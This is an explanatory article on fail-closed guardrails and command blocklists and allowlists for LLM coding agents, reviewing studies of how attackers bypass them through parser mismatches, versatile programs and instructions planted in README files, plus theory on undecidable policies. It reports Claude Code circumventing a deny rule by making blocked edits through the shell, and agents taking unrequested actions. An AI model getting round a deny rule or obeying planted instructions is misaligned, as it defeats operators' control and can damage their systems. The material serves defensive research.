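# Fail-closed guardrails and lists of forbidden inputs for LLM agents

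## What does it mean for an agent's guardrail to fail closed?

An LLM agent combines a large language model (LLM), which produces text, with software that acts on some of that text. The model requests an action, such as running a program, editing a file or querying a database, through a structured request called a tool call. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. A guardrail (or guard) is software outside the model that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can stop them. A guardrail fails closed if it blocks an action when it breaks, times out or cannot interpret the action, and fails open if it lets the action through in those cases.

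Agents that work in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, are the clearest example. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a design shared by Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. In this design, a layer of ordinary software called the harness carries requests and responses between a model and a set of tools. One of the tools runs shell commands, lines of text that the operating system turns into running programs. The model writes new commands for each task, which makes the agent useful but also means that nobody can list in advance what it will run.

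The guard usually sits in the harness. When the model emits a tool call, the guard inspects the tool's name and arguments before the harness either executes the call or sends a refusal back to the model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that receives the agent's current plan along with the proposed call and returns one of three verdicts: pass, block, or corrective feedback that lets the agent try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

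*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, gives the usual argument for putting the check in the execution layer and not in the model's instructions. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing around it limits what it can do, and an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the execution layer refuses the action. Anthropic likewise explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, but Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules.

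### The three-list gate

Most terminal agents sort commands with three lists. In Chen and Lin's general model the steps run as follows.

1. The guard compares the command with a blocklist (many products say "denylist"), a list of forbidden items. A match ends the matter, and no later step can reverse it.
2. It compares the command with an allowlist, a list of permitted items. A match lets the command run without anyone's approval.
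3. Everything else falls to an "ask" list, which in most products nobody writes down, since it is simply the remainder. The guard escalates these commands, handing each to another decider: the user or, in some newer designs, a second model.

Chen and Lin also define the blocklist formally. A deny rule *r* is a function that takes a command *c* and its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A blocklist *L* blocks the pair (*c*, *a*) when at least one *r* in *L* returns true. If every rule returns false, the list neither blocks nor approves the pair, which is why Chen and Lin call it "a purely negative specification". If the blocklist is the only guard, the command then runs. By contrast, an item missing from an allowlist does not pass automatically.

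Products order the later steps differently. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, however specific the others are. An ask rule therefore produces a prompt even if a narrower allow rule covers the same call. According to Docker's *Permissions* page, Docker's agent software checks allow rules before ask rules, so a call that matches both runs without a prompt. Anthropic's kit for developers building their own agents has six steps: the operator's custom checks, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function in the developer's own program that decides any remaining calls.

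Whether a guardrail fails closed depends almost entirely on how it handles calls that match none of its lists. Docker's software labels each call safe, destructive or unknown. If no rule matches an unknown call, two of the four safety modes ask the user, the "restricted" mode denies the call, and the "autonomous" mode runs it. Docker describes "restricted" as the fail-closed profile for runs with no person present, but warns against relying on it as a security boundary. For real isolation it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a running program can reach, whatever the guardrail decided. Anthropic's kit has a comparable "dontAsk" mode, which denies any call that would otherwise prompt the user.

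A guardrail that asks a person for approval fails closed only to the extent that the person actually decides. Chen and Lin cite data in which users approved 93% of requests, and conclude that the ask list largely becomes a second allowlist.

### One harmless command, two guards

Suppose an agent drafting a project schedule proposes to run `cal`, a Unix program that prints a calendar. The program changes no files and contacts no other machine. Few people use it, and in this example neither of two guards has an entry for it.

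The first guard is a blocklist of forty destructive commands. It finds no match, so `cal` runs. The second guard contains explicit descriptions of what forty common read-only commands can do. Commands with such descriptions are called *modelled*, and the guard permits only those. `cal` isn't one of them, so the guard refuses it or holds it until somebody approves it. This is a false denial, a legitimate action that the guard refuses or delays. Delays count because an agent that needs approval at eleven in the evening, while its user is asleep, has to wait until morning.

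The blocklist guard handled `cal` better, but it let the program run only because nothing on its list matched. For the same reason, it would also allow an equally obscure program that erases files the operator wanted to keep. This is a false allow, an action that breaks the policy but that the guard permits. The second guard would hold that program, just as it held `cal`.

Neither guard could distinguish the two programs, and the default determined which kind of error this gap caused. Chen and Lin found such gaps in real blocklists. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the 1,709 they collected could not fully block the operations they were meant to block.

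### Closed on a fault, closed on ignorance

Both imaginary guards were working properly, but "fail closed" also covers the case where the guard itself stops working. A guard is closed *on a fault* if it withholds permission after a crash, a timeout or a malformed reply, and closed *on ignorance* if it withholds permission when no rule or model covers the action. In practice, guards have one property without the other often enough that it is worth asking which one a vendor means.

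*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) presents a guard of the first kind only. It screens the prompts that programmers send to a coding agent for passwords, personal data and company secrets. A language model compares each prompt with a written policy that defines eight sensitive categories. The guard blocks the prompt if this classifier exceeds its time limit (ten seconds by default), cannot be reached, or returns something other than a recognised verdict. The paper's reasoning is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm is only an annoyance. But if the classifier is working normally and detects nothing sensitive, the guard lets the prompt through. In a test on 927 prompts, the guard let through 13 of the 368 it should have stopped, and a stricter timeout would not have caught them.

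The results also suggest that the word "fault" is open to interpretation. About a tenth of the classifier's replies (93 of 927) broke the required format, and a looser extraction step recovered a verdict from them. The design's own rule, read literally, would have blocked all 93 prompts regardless of their content. Office users understandably wouldn't want that, but recovering verdicts this way makes the guarantee depend on what the guard counts as a malformed reply.

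Some guards are deliberately open in both senses. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) puts four small deterministic checks in front of a simulated airline's customer-service agent. Each check reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. A call that no check rejects goes ahead. If a check crashes, the harness logs the error and lets the call go ahead, because the researchers did not want bugs in their checks to create new false denials.

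This raised the share of trials in which the agent succeeded from 29.6% to 42.0% with the small model gpt-4o-mini, and from 61.2% to 71.6% with gpt-5.2 in a run that was not replicated. The airline's tools execute any well-formed request, including ones that the airline's policy forbids, so even a few checks for known violations had many forbidden requests to catch. The drawback is that the protection lapses whenever a check crashes. That seems acceptable when the risk is a mistaken cancellation in a simulation, but not when it is the deletion of a production database.

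Claude Code combines the senses the other way round, failing closed on ignorance although some of its checks can fail open when they break. If it cannot fully parse a shell command, it asks for approval instead of treating the command as read-only. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, because they exceed what its analysis can parse. An operator can add further checks, called hooks, that run before each tool call, and some of these work by calling a tool on a separate server. If that server is not connected, or the tool returns an error, Anthropic specifies that execution continues. The ordinary permission rules still apply, but the failed hook cannot block a call the operator relied on it to stop.

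*LEANGUARD* (2026) gives a stricter example of failing closed when a guard lacks information. It describes a guard for tool-using agents that was verified with the proof checker Lean. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the guard stopped 13% of the calls it blocked because they used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. It stopped these calls without evidence that any particular one was harmful.

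*External Admission Boundary for Pre-Execution AI Action Control* (Felix B., 2026) proposes the rule "No admission = no execution", which covers faults but doesn't require a guardrail to block actions it doesn't recognize. The paper was an individual proposal to the internet's standards body and expired in November 2026 without becoming a standard. Under its rule, an action must wait for an allow decision from an authority outside the system that acts. The action must not run after a denial, a timeout, missing evidence, an invalid response or an unreachable authority. Nearly all of these are faults. The authority could still satisfy the proposal while using a blocklist and approving whatever is not on it, so blocking unrecognized actions needs a separate requirement about how the authority decides.

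### Where the rule comes from

The preference for denying permission by default is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, list eight design principles for systems that several people share. One is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argue that designers of a large system won't consider every object adequately, so it is safer to deny access by default.

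Their second argument is about mistakes in the mechanism itself. If a mechanism grants permission explicitly, a mistake tends to refuse access to someone who should have it, and people notice that quickly. If it works by exclusion instead, a mistake tends to give access to someone who shouldn't have it, and people may never notice that in normal use.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a rule that wrongly refuses access is noticed quickly, while one that wrongly allows it can go unnoticed. The first claim is weaker for agents because it assumes that a person runs into the refusal and complains. An agent can respond by trying something else, and the faulty rule may go unreported for months. The second claim has held up. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tests with the small model, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. Saltzer and Schroeder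 did not treat failing closed as an absolute rule. They thought design principles like this one serve best as warnings, and that a design that breaks one deserves careful review. By that standard, a guard that fails open needs an explanation, which Reddy and colleagues give.

Thirty years later, the firewall developer Marcus Ranum (2005) made the case more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*. First on the list is "Default Permit", as practised by early network administrators who switched off a few risky incoming services and let all other traffic through. Second is "Enumerating Badness", or cataloguing everything harmful. Ranum points out that a typical antivirus package knew more than 75,000 viruses, while his own computer had about 30 legitimate programs, which are easier to track. He treats a product's need for regular updates to its list of threats as a sign that it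 enumerates badness.

Ranum expects executives to object that a company's network is too complicated for anyone to know every program on it, and he replies that a chief technology officer ought to know what the technology is doing. That answer may be enough for a company's software inventory, but it is weaker for agents, because his argument depends on the list of legitimate programs being short and on each entry meaning something definite. A calendar program does one thing, but permitting a shell or a Python interpreter, which is also a single entry on a list of 30, permits almost any behaviour. A list of what an agent may do therefore has to specify arguments and effects as well as program names.

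A third tradition, language-theoretic security (LangSec), supplies a way to do that. Its work began to appear in print around 2011. LANGSEC's *The Tower of Babel* blames much of the internet's insecurity on improvised input handling. The proposed remedy is to define the valid inputs as a formal language, an exactly specified set of strings, and to write a recogniser that accepts those strings and rejects all others. Such a grammar is in effect an allowlist that can cover infinitely many inputs with a finite description. The LANGSEC slogan, "Full Recognition Before Processing!", means that the program should finish checking the whole input before it acts on any of it. The opposite practice, scattering checks among the code that does the work, is called a "shotgun parser".

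LangSec's proponents attach two conditions that are hard for an agent's guard to meet. First, the sender and receiver of a message must interpret it identically. If the guard parses a command differently from the shell, it has checked something other than what the shell will run. Second, recognition must be feasible. If an input language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation, no program can recognise the valid or expected inputs in every case, and no amount of testing changes this. LangSec therefore advises avoiding such languages, but a coding agent's guard cannot do so because the agent writes shell scripts and Python programs. It can restrict the agent to the parts of those languages the guard can analyse, or it can return "undecided" for the rest, meaning it cannot show that the action is permitted or that it is forbidden.

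## How well do lists of commands protect a machine?

Most guards for terminal agents rely mainly on comparing the text of each command with a list of patterns, a cruder method than using a grammar. The operator cares about what a command does, but a pattern describes what it looks like, and many differently written commands can delete the same file. A list protects a machine only as far as it covers those variants. In June 2026, Chen and Lin measured how far blocklists cover them. In November, Li tested the command checkers of eight coding agents and found that lists of permitted programs also have gaps (*ParseGap*, 2026).

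### What counts as blocking an operation

People who write blocklists rarely record what each rule is for, so Chen and Lin had to infer it. They first define operations by their effects. Let *S* be the set of all possible states of some part of a machine, such as its file system. An operation *o* is a function from *S* to *S*. A command *c* with arguments *a* performs *o* if running it on a machine in state *s* leaves the machine in state *o*(*s*). Two programs that work quite differently inside perform the same operation if they produce the same result.

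Combining deny rules with operations gives the definitions that the study depends on:

- A blocklist blocks an operation if it stops at least one command that performs it.
- It blocks the operation fully if it stops every command on the machine that performs it.
- It blocks the operation incompletely if it stops at least one such command and misses at least one other.

Chen and Lin call each missed command a bypass. A bypass can be an ordinary program doing something its manual describes, so it needs no software flaw.

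Under these definitions, a list with no rule against an operation doesn't count as failing to block it. The study assumes that an author who stops one command from doing something wants to stop every other command that does the same thing, which is usually reasonable. For example, six rules in one of the paper's lists each stop a common program from displaying files of environment settings, where projects often keep passwords. The author presumably wanted to keep those files unread. But an author who bans a command for erasing whole directories may be willing to allow one that removes a single file, and the study would still score that list as incomplete.

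The study covers seven file operations: reading to the screen, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing the owner. It excludes running code because that leaves no single trace in the file system. The effect of a rule against an interpreter is measured by the file operations the interpreter can perform.

### How ShellSieve finds the gaps

Chen and Lin built a program called ShellSieve that uses the same steps to work out which operations a list blocks and which operations each program on the machine can perform. A program is a bypass if the list doesn't stop it and it can perform an operation that the list blocks.

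1. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reads the program's help text, its manual pages and any entry in GTFOBins, a community catalogue of standard Unix programs that intruders misuse. It then proposes arguments with which the program would perform one of the seven operations alone, without being chained to another program.
2. ShellSieve runs the proposed command in a sandbox on files created for the test and checks the result. For reading, it plants a marker in a file and looks for the marker in the program's output. For deletion, it checks whether the file has gone. For a change of permissions, it starts from a different setting than the target, so that a command that does nothing cannot pass.
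3. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and can revise its proposal, up to five times.

The second step makes the results credible, because language models sometimes invent options that a program doesn't have, and an invented option fails when ShellSieve runs it. The model can still overlook a bypass, so Chen and Lin treat their figures as a lower bound. That is right for the number of bypasses, but each list's author may not have wanted to stop all of them.

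The evaluation took three hours and $25 in model fees, so an attacker could run it too. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who has read the list and can influence which commands the agent proposes, for instance by hiding instructions in a file the agent reads. An attacker could plausibly have read the list, since many projects publish theirs with their code.

### What the 1,709 lists missed

The sample contained 1,000 blocklists for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex, all from public projects on GitHub. The Claude Code lists were drawn at random from 24,453 projects that had one. The full sample held 13,332 rules, or about eight per list. Most lists came from small projects, and only 11 came from projects with 1,000 or more stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Chen and Lin tested every list against the programs in a standard installation of Debian,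 a common version of Linux.

Among the lists that blocked a given operation at all, the share that did so incompletely ranged from 69.0% for the best-covered operation to 98.6% for the worst. The most popular projects did somewhat better, with the lowest share on four of the seven operations, but no popularity group fell below 44.4% on any operation. The most popular group had 11 lists, so a few careful authors could account for the difference. The choice of agent mattered little, and no agent's share fell below 46.2%.

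Repairing the lists would take a lot of work. To block file reading fully, a list's author would have to add 217 commands on average, and at least 200 in every case. The averages were 98 for creating files, 97 for writing, 54 for deleting and 39 for copying. Fully blocking every operation that a list already tried to block took 180 additions on average and up to 603. This overall average is lower than the figure for reading because many lists don't try to block reading. These numbers are for a fresh installation. A developer's machine has more software on it, and each new program may open another gap. Ranum made much the same complaint about antivirus catalogues, which always need another update.

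Permission and ownership operations, by contrast, needed only 3 and 11 more commands on average, because few programs perform them. A complete list is practical for these operations, though at least 69.0% of the authors who tried had not produced one.

### Why the lists have gaps

Chen and Lin tested three explanations and considered two of them confirmed. One is that list authors leave out programs they have never heard of. The study measured how well known each program is by its rank in Debian's survey of which software its users have installed. Less popular programs were more likely to be bypasses, and the trend was statistically significant. The paper contradicts itself, however, by describing the trend as present for all seven operations and also as essentially absent for deletion. The trend fits the explanation, although list authors might also skip rare programs because they don't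 expect an agent to use them.

The other confirmed explanation is versatility. Some programs do several jobs, and an author may leave one off the list to keep its harmless uses available. The 35 programs that could perform more than one of the operations got past a median of 664 lists each, compared with 281 for the 109 programs that could perform only one. The difference is significant, though small to moderate in size (Cliff's delta of 0.30, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation). It is weak evidence that authors left these programs off on purpose, because the study adds up each program's bypasses across all seven operations. A program that performs more of them has more chances to get past a list, even if authors never thought about it.

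Chen and Lin reject the explanation that list authors miss programs whose dangerous abilities are hidden behind another apparent purpose. They tested it using TLDR pages, short community-written summaries of what each program is commonly used for. A program was a bypass for an operation 40.1% of the time when its summary mentioned that operation, and 5.7% of the time when it didn't. They conclude that the missed commands are "documented in plain sight". However, a program whose summary mentions reading files can almost certainly read files, while most of the others cannot, so the first group would contain a higher share of bypasses even if list authors overlooked hidden abilities more often.

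The causes may be less settled than the paper suggests, but the lists still have gaps. Professional maintenance doesn't reliably prevent them, since Chen and Lin also found an omission in the list of interpreters and shells that Anthropic builds into Claude Code's automatic mode.

### Would a list of permitted programs do better?

The obvious alternative to listing forbidden commands is to list the programs that may run. Li tested this approach on Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex. In all eight products, a checker parses the text of a command to determine whether to approve it, then passes the same text to a shell, which parses it again independently.

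The test program, ParseGap, gives each command to the vendor's unmodified checker. Separately, it runs the command in Bash, a widely used shell, inside an isolated container and records which programs start and which files change. A violation is a command that the checker permits although its recorded effects break the policy. Commands that do nothing forbidden are not counted, which leaves 4,174 test cases. The main policy is read-only. It permits 18 programs for inspecting files, six read-only functions of the version-control program git, and restricted forms of two other programs. A command breaks the policy if it makes a lasting change to a file or starts a program that is not on the list.

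The read-only allowlist did help, though it let some attacks through in every product. Li also tested a configuration that combined a broad set of permitted programs with a list of forbidden ones. Of 968 attack commands, six of the eight checkers let more through under that configuration than under the read-only allowlist, and the other two showed no change. Gemini CLI's share rose from 4.2% to 22.3%, and Qwen Code's from 43.3% to 87.0%. Part of the increase may be actions that a blocklist's author would tolerate, because the test judged both configurations by the read-only policy.

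Li traced the violations to 17 root causes, of which 15 are defects and two are permissive default settings. Thirteen of them lie at three boundaries where the machine can do something different from what the checker approved.

Seven root causes are at the parsing boundary, where the checker and the shell differ in where they end one command and begin the next, or in which words they treat as part of a command. One was in an open-source parser that both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use, and it hid a second command from the deny rules of both products. LangSec's proponents warn about this failure when they insist that sender and receiver interpret a message identically.

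At the utility boundary, the checker and the shell agree on which programs will run, but a permitted program does something forbidden because of its arguments, settings or redirections. Many programs that people use only to look at files can also write a file or start another program, and a list of program names can't separate these uses. The five root causes at this boundary affected every product. Each checker let through between 9 and 47 of the 55 test commands built only from permitted programs.

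| Agent | Utility cases permitted (of 55) | Harmless read-only commands held up (of 161) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 28 |
| Codex | 39 | 37 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 4 |
| Cline | 44 | 0 |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 3 |

The last column shows how often each checker withheld automatic approval from a harmless command in a separate test. (Cline's figure there comes from its standard check, because it has no equivalent of the read-only policy for that test.) The two checkers that let through the fewest utility cases also held up many harmless commands. But frequent interruptions don't guarantee protection. Codex held up the most harmless commands and still permitted 39 of the 55 utility cases.

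Better parsing would not have closed this gap, because parsing errors did not cause these failures. An early prototype of ShellPlan, Li's replacement guard, had no descriptions of what each program's arguments do, and it permitted 32 of the 55 cases. Forbidding particular arguments helps somewhat. Mistral Vibe, which has 15 hand-written checks for individual programs, let through 20 cases, fewer than most. But a list of forbidden arguments is still a blocklist, and it has the same problem on a smaller scale.

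The third boundary is confinement, where the decision to approve a command also changes the sandbox it runs in. Li found one root cause of this kind, in Codex. On its own, Codex's read-only sandbox prevented lasting file changes in all 55 utility cases. When the user added allow rules for the inspection programs, 39 of the 55 matched a rule and ran without a sandbox, even though the user had asked for a read-only one.

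It is debatable whether this is a defect. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation page for the feature, defines "allow" as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting," so a developer who has read the page knows what an allow rule does. OpenAI (2026) describes using the feature this way inside the company so that common harmless commands run without delay. Still, Li has a good argument for treating it as a failure. The developer in the test had chosen a read-only sandbox and then added some file-reading programs to the allowlist, and nothing about that combination suggests that those programs may now write anywhere. The design also makes mistakes in the allowlist more serious, because an overly broad entry removes both the prompt and the sandbox.

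The other four root causes fall outside the boundaries. In Qwen Code, a user's allow rule could override the checker's decision to ask for approval. Codex's classifier for dangerous commands passed many destructive ones as safe. The remaining two are default settings that permit shell commands when no person is present.

### From a permissive checker to an actual effect

A checker's wrong answer does no harm until an agent issues the command, so Li had two language models operate the real products and directly instructed them to run the test commands. Forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations of product and model. The user had configured restrictions in 14 of these, and the other two used Continue with a default that permits shell commands. In trials with restrictions, the forbidden effect occurred 32 times out of 33 with gpt-5.6-luna and 24 times out of 33 with deepseek-v4.1-flash.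 In six of the nine deepseek-v4.1-flash trials without a forbidden effect, the model never issued a shell command, so the guard had nothing to block.

These trials gave the models direct instructions, so they show what the guards permit but not how often an attacker could get a model to try. A smaller test came closer to a real attack by placing the instructions in a project's README file, which agents routinely read. With OpenCode, the effect occurred in four of four trials for the first model and two of four for the second. With Roo Code, it occurred in five of five and one of five. The difference suggests that the choice of model can matter a lot, although the samples are tiny.

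The tests also covered only particular versions. Li reported the new defects to the developers on November 22, 2026, and did not publish the exact triggers, to give the developers time to fix them. Active development of two of the products, Roo Code and Continue, had already stopped.

Li counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 that describe ways around an agent's approval of shell commands. Fifty-eight concern ten mainstream products, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and 113 concern the open-source agent OpenClaw alone. These counts depend on how many people look for flaws and how openly each project publishes them, so they don't show that OpenClaw is about twice as weak as the other ten combined.

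### What blocklists are good for

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, provide the best evidence for blocklists. They gave six agents 23 coding tasks, planted misleading or malicious material in the agents' surroundings, and compared results with individual security settings switched on and off. They counted the legitimate work completed and the attacks that succeeded, over 2,500 trials with a single model. Blocklists reduced the effects of attacks, and agents completed more legitimate work with them than without. Allowlists also reduced attacks, but agents completed slightly less legitimate work with them.

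Stronger restrictions interfere much more with legitimate work. In the same benchmark, cutting off the network reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agents' score for legitimate work fell by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode lowered that score by 34.0 points. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they restricted network access, file access and privileges through the operating system. Under the strictest policy, all twelve agents they tested cost more to run, and their task success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points.

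Blocklists did well in one study and badly in another mostly because the attackers were different. Zhu and colleagues planted attacks in the tasks and measured what changed when the list was on. Chen and Lin asked whether someone who had read the list could still get around it. A blocklist can stop many attacks that take the obvious form but do little to stop a person looking for another way. Zhu and colleagues also saw individual cases in which a forbidden operation was still possible through permitted commands.

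Blocklists are easy to write and quick to run. In one of Li's benchmarks, Roo Code's checker, which compares commands with lists of permitted and forbidden prefixes, added about two milliseconds per task, while a remote language model acting as judge added about six seconds. However, the judge reduced successful attacks from 62 of 90 to 6, while Roo Code's checker reduced them only to 56. Another advantage of lists is that anyone can see which rule stopped a command, which is harder with a learned text detector.

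I think the strongest design argument for blocklists is that some prohibitions are absolute, and a deny rule expresses them plainly.

Claude Code blocks a compound command if any part of it is forbidden, and runs one without a prompt only if every part qualifies. A rule that forbids a whole tool removes it from the model's context, so the model cannot reach the tool by rewording a call. According to the University of Vermont's guidance for its staff and students, users cannot reverse a prohibition that administrators set centrally, though they can widen the sandbox's limits on reading files. In Codex, "forbidden" overrides every other decision, and whoever writes a rule can attach a reason and suggest an alternative command.

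According to Anthropic's documentation, an extension that the user installs can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has neither centrally managed settings nor an organisation's login.

Deny rules are also firmer than written instructions, because Claude Code applies them the same way every time. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which developers tell Claude Code how to behave. "Never run npm publish", which forbids releasing a software package, has an equivalent deny rule, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" has none because someone or something must judge what counts as a secret. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules that Yan extracted had a matching built-in control, depending on how close a match the study required. A blocklist is therefore a good place for the few prohibitions that fit it, but it can't cover most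 of what developers want to forbid.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) shows what a disciplined list might look like. Each entry is there to counter a known kind of attack on the software supply chain, and the list is enforced by ordinary code that developers can test. The list does nothing about attacks that nobody has catalogued.

Vendors are cautious about how much a list can do. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile" and recommends the sandbox where a limit must hold. OpenAI combines its own command rules with a sandbox and a network policy. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, seems to have gone further. In *Executes commands without permission*, positron reported that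 a July 2025 version had deleted a file without authorisation. A later reply on the company's forum mentioned that Cursor was deprecating its denylist.

### What nobody has measured yet

Neither of the two main studies covers the network. Chen and Lin left it out because they would have had to simulate the outside servers, and Li ran the test commands in containers with no connection. Li also left out commands that read files outside the project. Stealing a password takes two steps, reading it and sending it somewhere. Chen and Lin measured only the first, and Li measured neither. It is unknown how many ways of sending data out a typical blocklist misses.

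The studies also don't show how often real attackers try any of this. That matters because a blocklist that covers the usual form of a command may be enough for an agent that nobody is attacking. There is some evidence, including in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, that such agents seldom test their limits.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment in which four coding agents, with their permission prompts switched off, rarely tried to cross the boundaries set for them. Without a guard, agents given a neutral instruction file crossed them in 4 of 60 runs. Other conditions produce higher rates. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions up to 17.1% of the time.

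A non-malicious agent can also work around a deny rule to finish its task. Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, recounts how Claude Code met a rule against editing a folder, made the same changes through the shell, and later apologised for not asking first. The rule was blocking the wrong folder. Bell Main had written the folder's path relative to the agent's working directory, so when the agent moved to a second project, the rule applied to a folder there instead of the intended one. Rashidi found that none of the enforcement mechanisms in the surveyed papers deals with errors in the policy itself. ShellSieve and ParseGap also cannot detect that a rule protects the wrong folder.

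## Why must a guard sometimes answer "undecided"?

The natural fix for a list that misses some harmful commands is a guard that works out each command's effects before the command runs. Such a guard can do much better than a list, but it cannot be right about every program. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) sets out exactly when a perfect guard is possible.

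### When a perfect guard exists

Amer and colleagues treat a language model as a generator, which turns a prompt and some random choices into an output, a finite string of characters. The generator is *full* if every finite string is its output for some prompt and some random choices. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output and always finishes by either blocking or passing the output. It is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything.

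A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any string and determine, in finitely many steps, whether the policy forbids it. For a full generator, the theorem has two parts:

- A decidable policy has an exact guard, and an undecidable policy has none.
- Any guard for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many outputs. If the guard is sound, it blocks infinitely many outputs that it should have passed.

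An algorithm that decides the policy is already an exact guard. Conversely, we can use an exact guard to decide whether any string *w* is forbidden. The guard also needs a prompt, so we try prompts and random choices one after another until the generator produces *w*. This search always ends because the generator is full. We then give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it, and its verdict is the answer. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard.

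A guard for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would turn it into a program that decides the policy, which is impossible. If the guard is sound, every mistake is a permitted output that it blocks.

The same argument applies to a guard that can also answer "undecided" and whose other two verdicts are always right. If it left only finitely many outputs undecided, a table could supply the missing verdicts, which would make the policy decidable. A guard that never errs about an undecidable policy must therefore leave infinitely many outputs undecided. Using a language model as the guard or adding randomness doesn't remove this limit. Amer and colleagues prove that any randomised guard for such a policy will, for some output, give the wrong verdict at least half the time.

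### Why effects are undecidable

A finite list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, so a blocklist can perfectly enforce the rule "no command may match these patterns". The lists that Chen and Lin studied had gaps because the people who wrote them wanted to forbid effects, which is a different policy.

A program's effects are harder to determine because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program *M*, we can write a second program that simulates *M* in isolation and then deletes a particular file. The second program deletes the file exactly when *M* stops. A guard that could always tell whether a program deletes that file would solve the halting problem, so no such guard exists.

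Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this to every non-trivial question about a program's behaviour, meaning any question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Rice defined behaviour as the results a program returns, but a program can do damage without returning a result. Amer and colleagues therefore restate the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. Any policy that depends only on a program's actions, and forbids some programs but not all, is undecidable.

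Running a program in isolation until it does something forbidden can confirm that it is harmful, though this may take a long time. If the program has done nothing forbidden so far, it might still do so a moment later, so waiting cannot in general confirm that it is harmless. An "allow" verdict therefore needs an argument that covers every possible run, and this favours failing closed.

Computer scientists won't find this very surprising. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that several of their results are close to known ones, such as Cohen's 1987 finding that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus. Their paper is most useful for showing how much the theorem leaves open.

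### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the number of strings, so it doesn't give an error rate. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs and any tolerance δ above zero, some sound guard has a probability below δ of blocking a permitted output. This guard passes the permitted members of a finite set of outputs whose total probability exceeds 1 − δ, and blocks everything else.

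Somebody has to know which members of a collection are permitted, and no single algorithm can work this out for every collection. But people can do it by hand for familiar commands, so an agent doing routine work might rarely get an "undecided" answer.

The theorem doesn't apply to a model that stops at a maximum output length, because such a model has finitely many possible outputs and a lookup table could in principle classify them all. But for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit. Restricting the programs is more practical. If a guard can calculate from a program's text the maximum number of steps it will take, the guard can run the program in isolation and observe what it does. Restricting only the format of programs doesn't make this possible, because they can still compute anything.

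A low average error rate also gives little protection when an attacker chooses the outputs. Suppose a fraction α of uses are hostile, the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ. If one use in a thousand is hostile, half the attempts succeed, and each success costs $100,000, the loss averages at least $50 per use, even if the guard almost never errs on ordinary work. With a sound guard, σ is zero, which is the main reason to accept its false denials.

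Another option is to monitor the program as it runs. A monitor that sees each action and can stop the program is exact for any fixed set of harmful actions, because it only has to check whether the next action is in the set. This is a good theoretical argument for a sandbox. But a monitor doesn't help when the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action, such as writing a script that somebody else will run later. It can also leave a task half finished, whereas a guard that judges the whole program first can refuse it before anything has changed.

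### Computing more than a program can do

A guard can be sound without determining a program's exact effects if it computes a larger set that is certain to contain them. This is called over-approximation. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a mathematical framework for doing this.

In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Cousot draws each possible run of a program as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. Testing follows some of the curves and may miss one that enters the zone. Abstract interpretation covers all the curves with a region. If the region doesn't overlap the zone, no run enters it. If the region does overlap the zone, the program may still be harmless, because the region includes points that no run reaches. Cousot calls a warning about a harmless program a false alarm and shows that automatic methods cannot avoid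 all false alarms.

The analyser works on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Søndergaard's *String Abstract Domains and Their Combination* gives the example of a variable that holds either "foo" or "zoo". An analyser that records only which characters the text may contain describes it as {f, o, z}. This description is safe to reason from because it includes both real values, although it also fits "zoffo" and infinitely many other strings.

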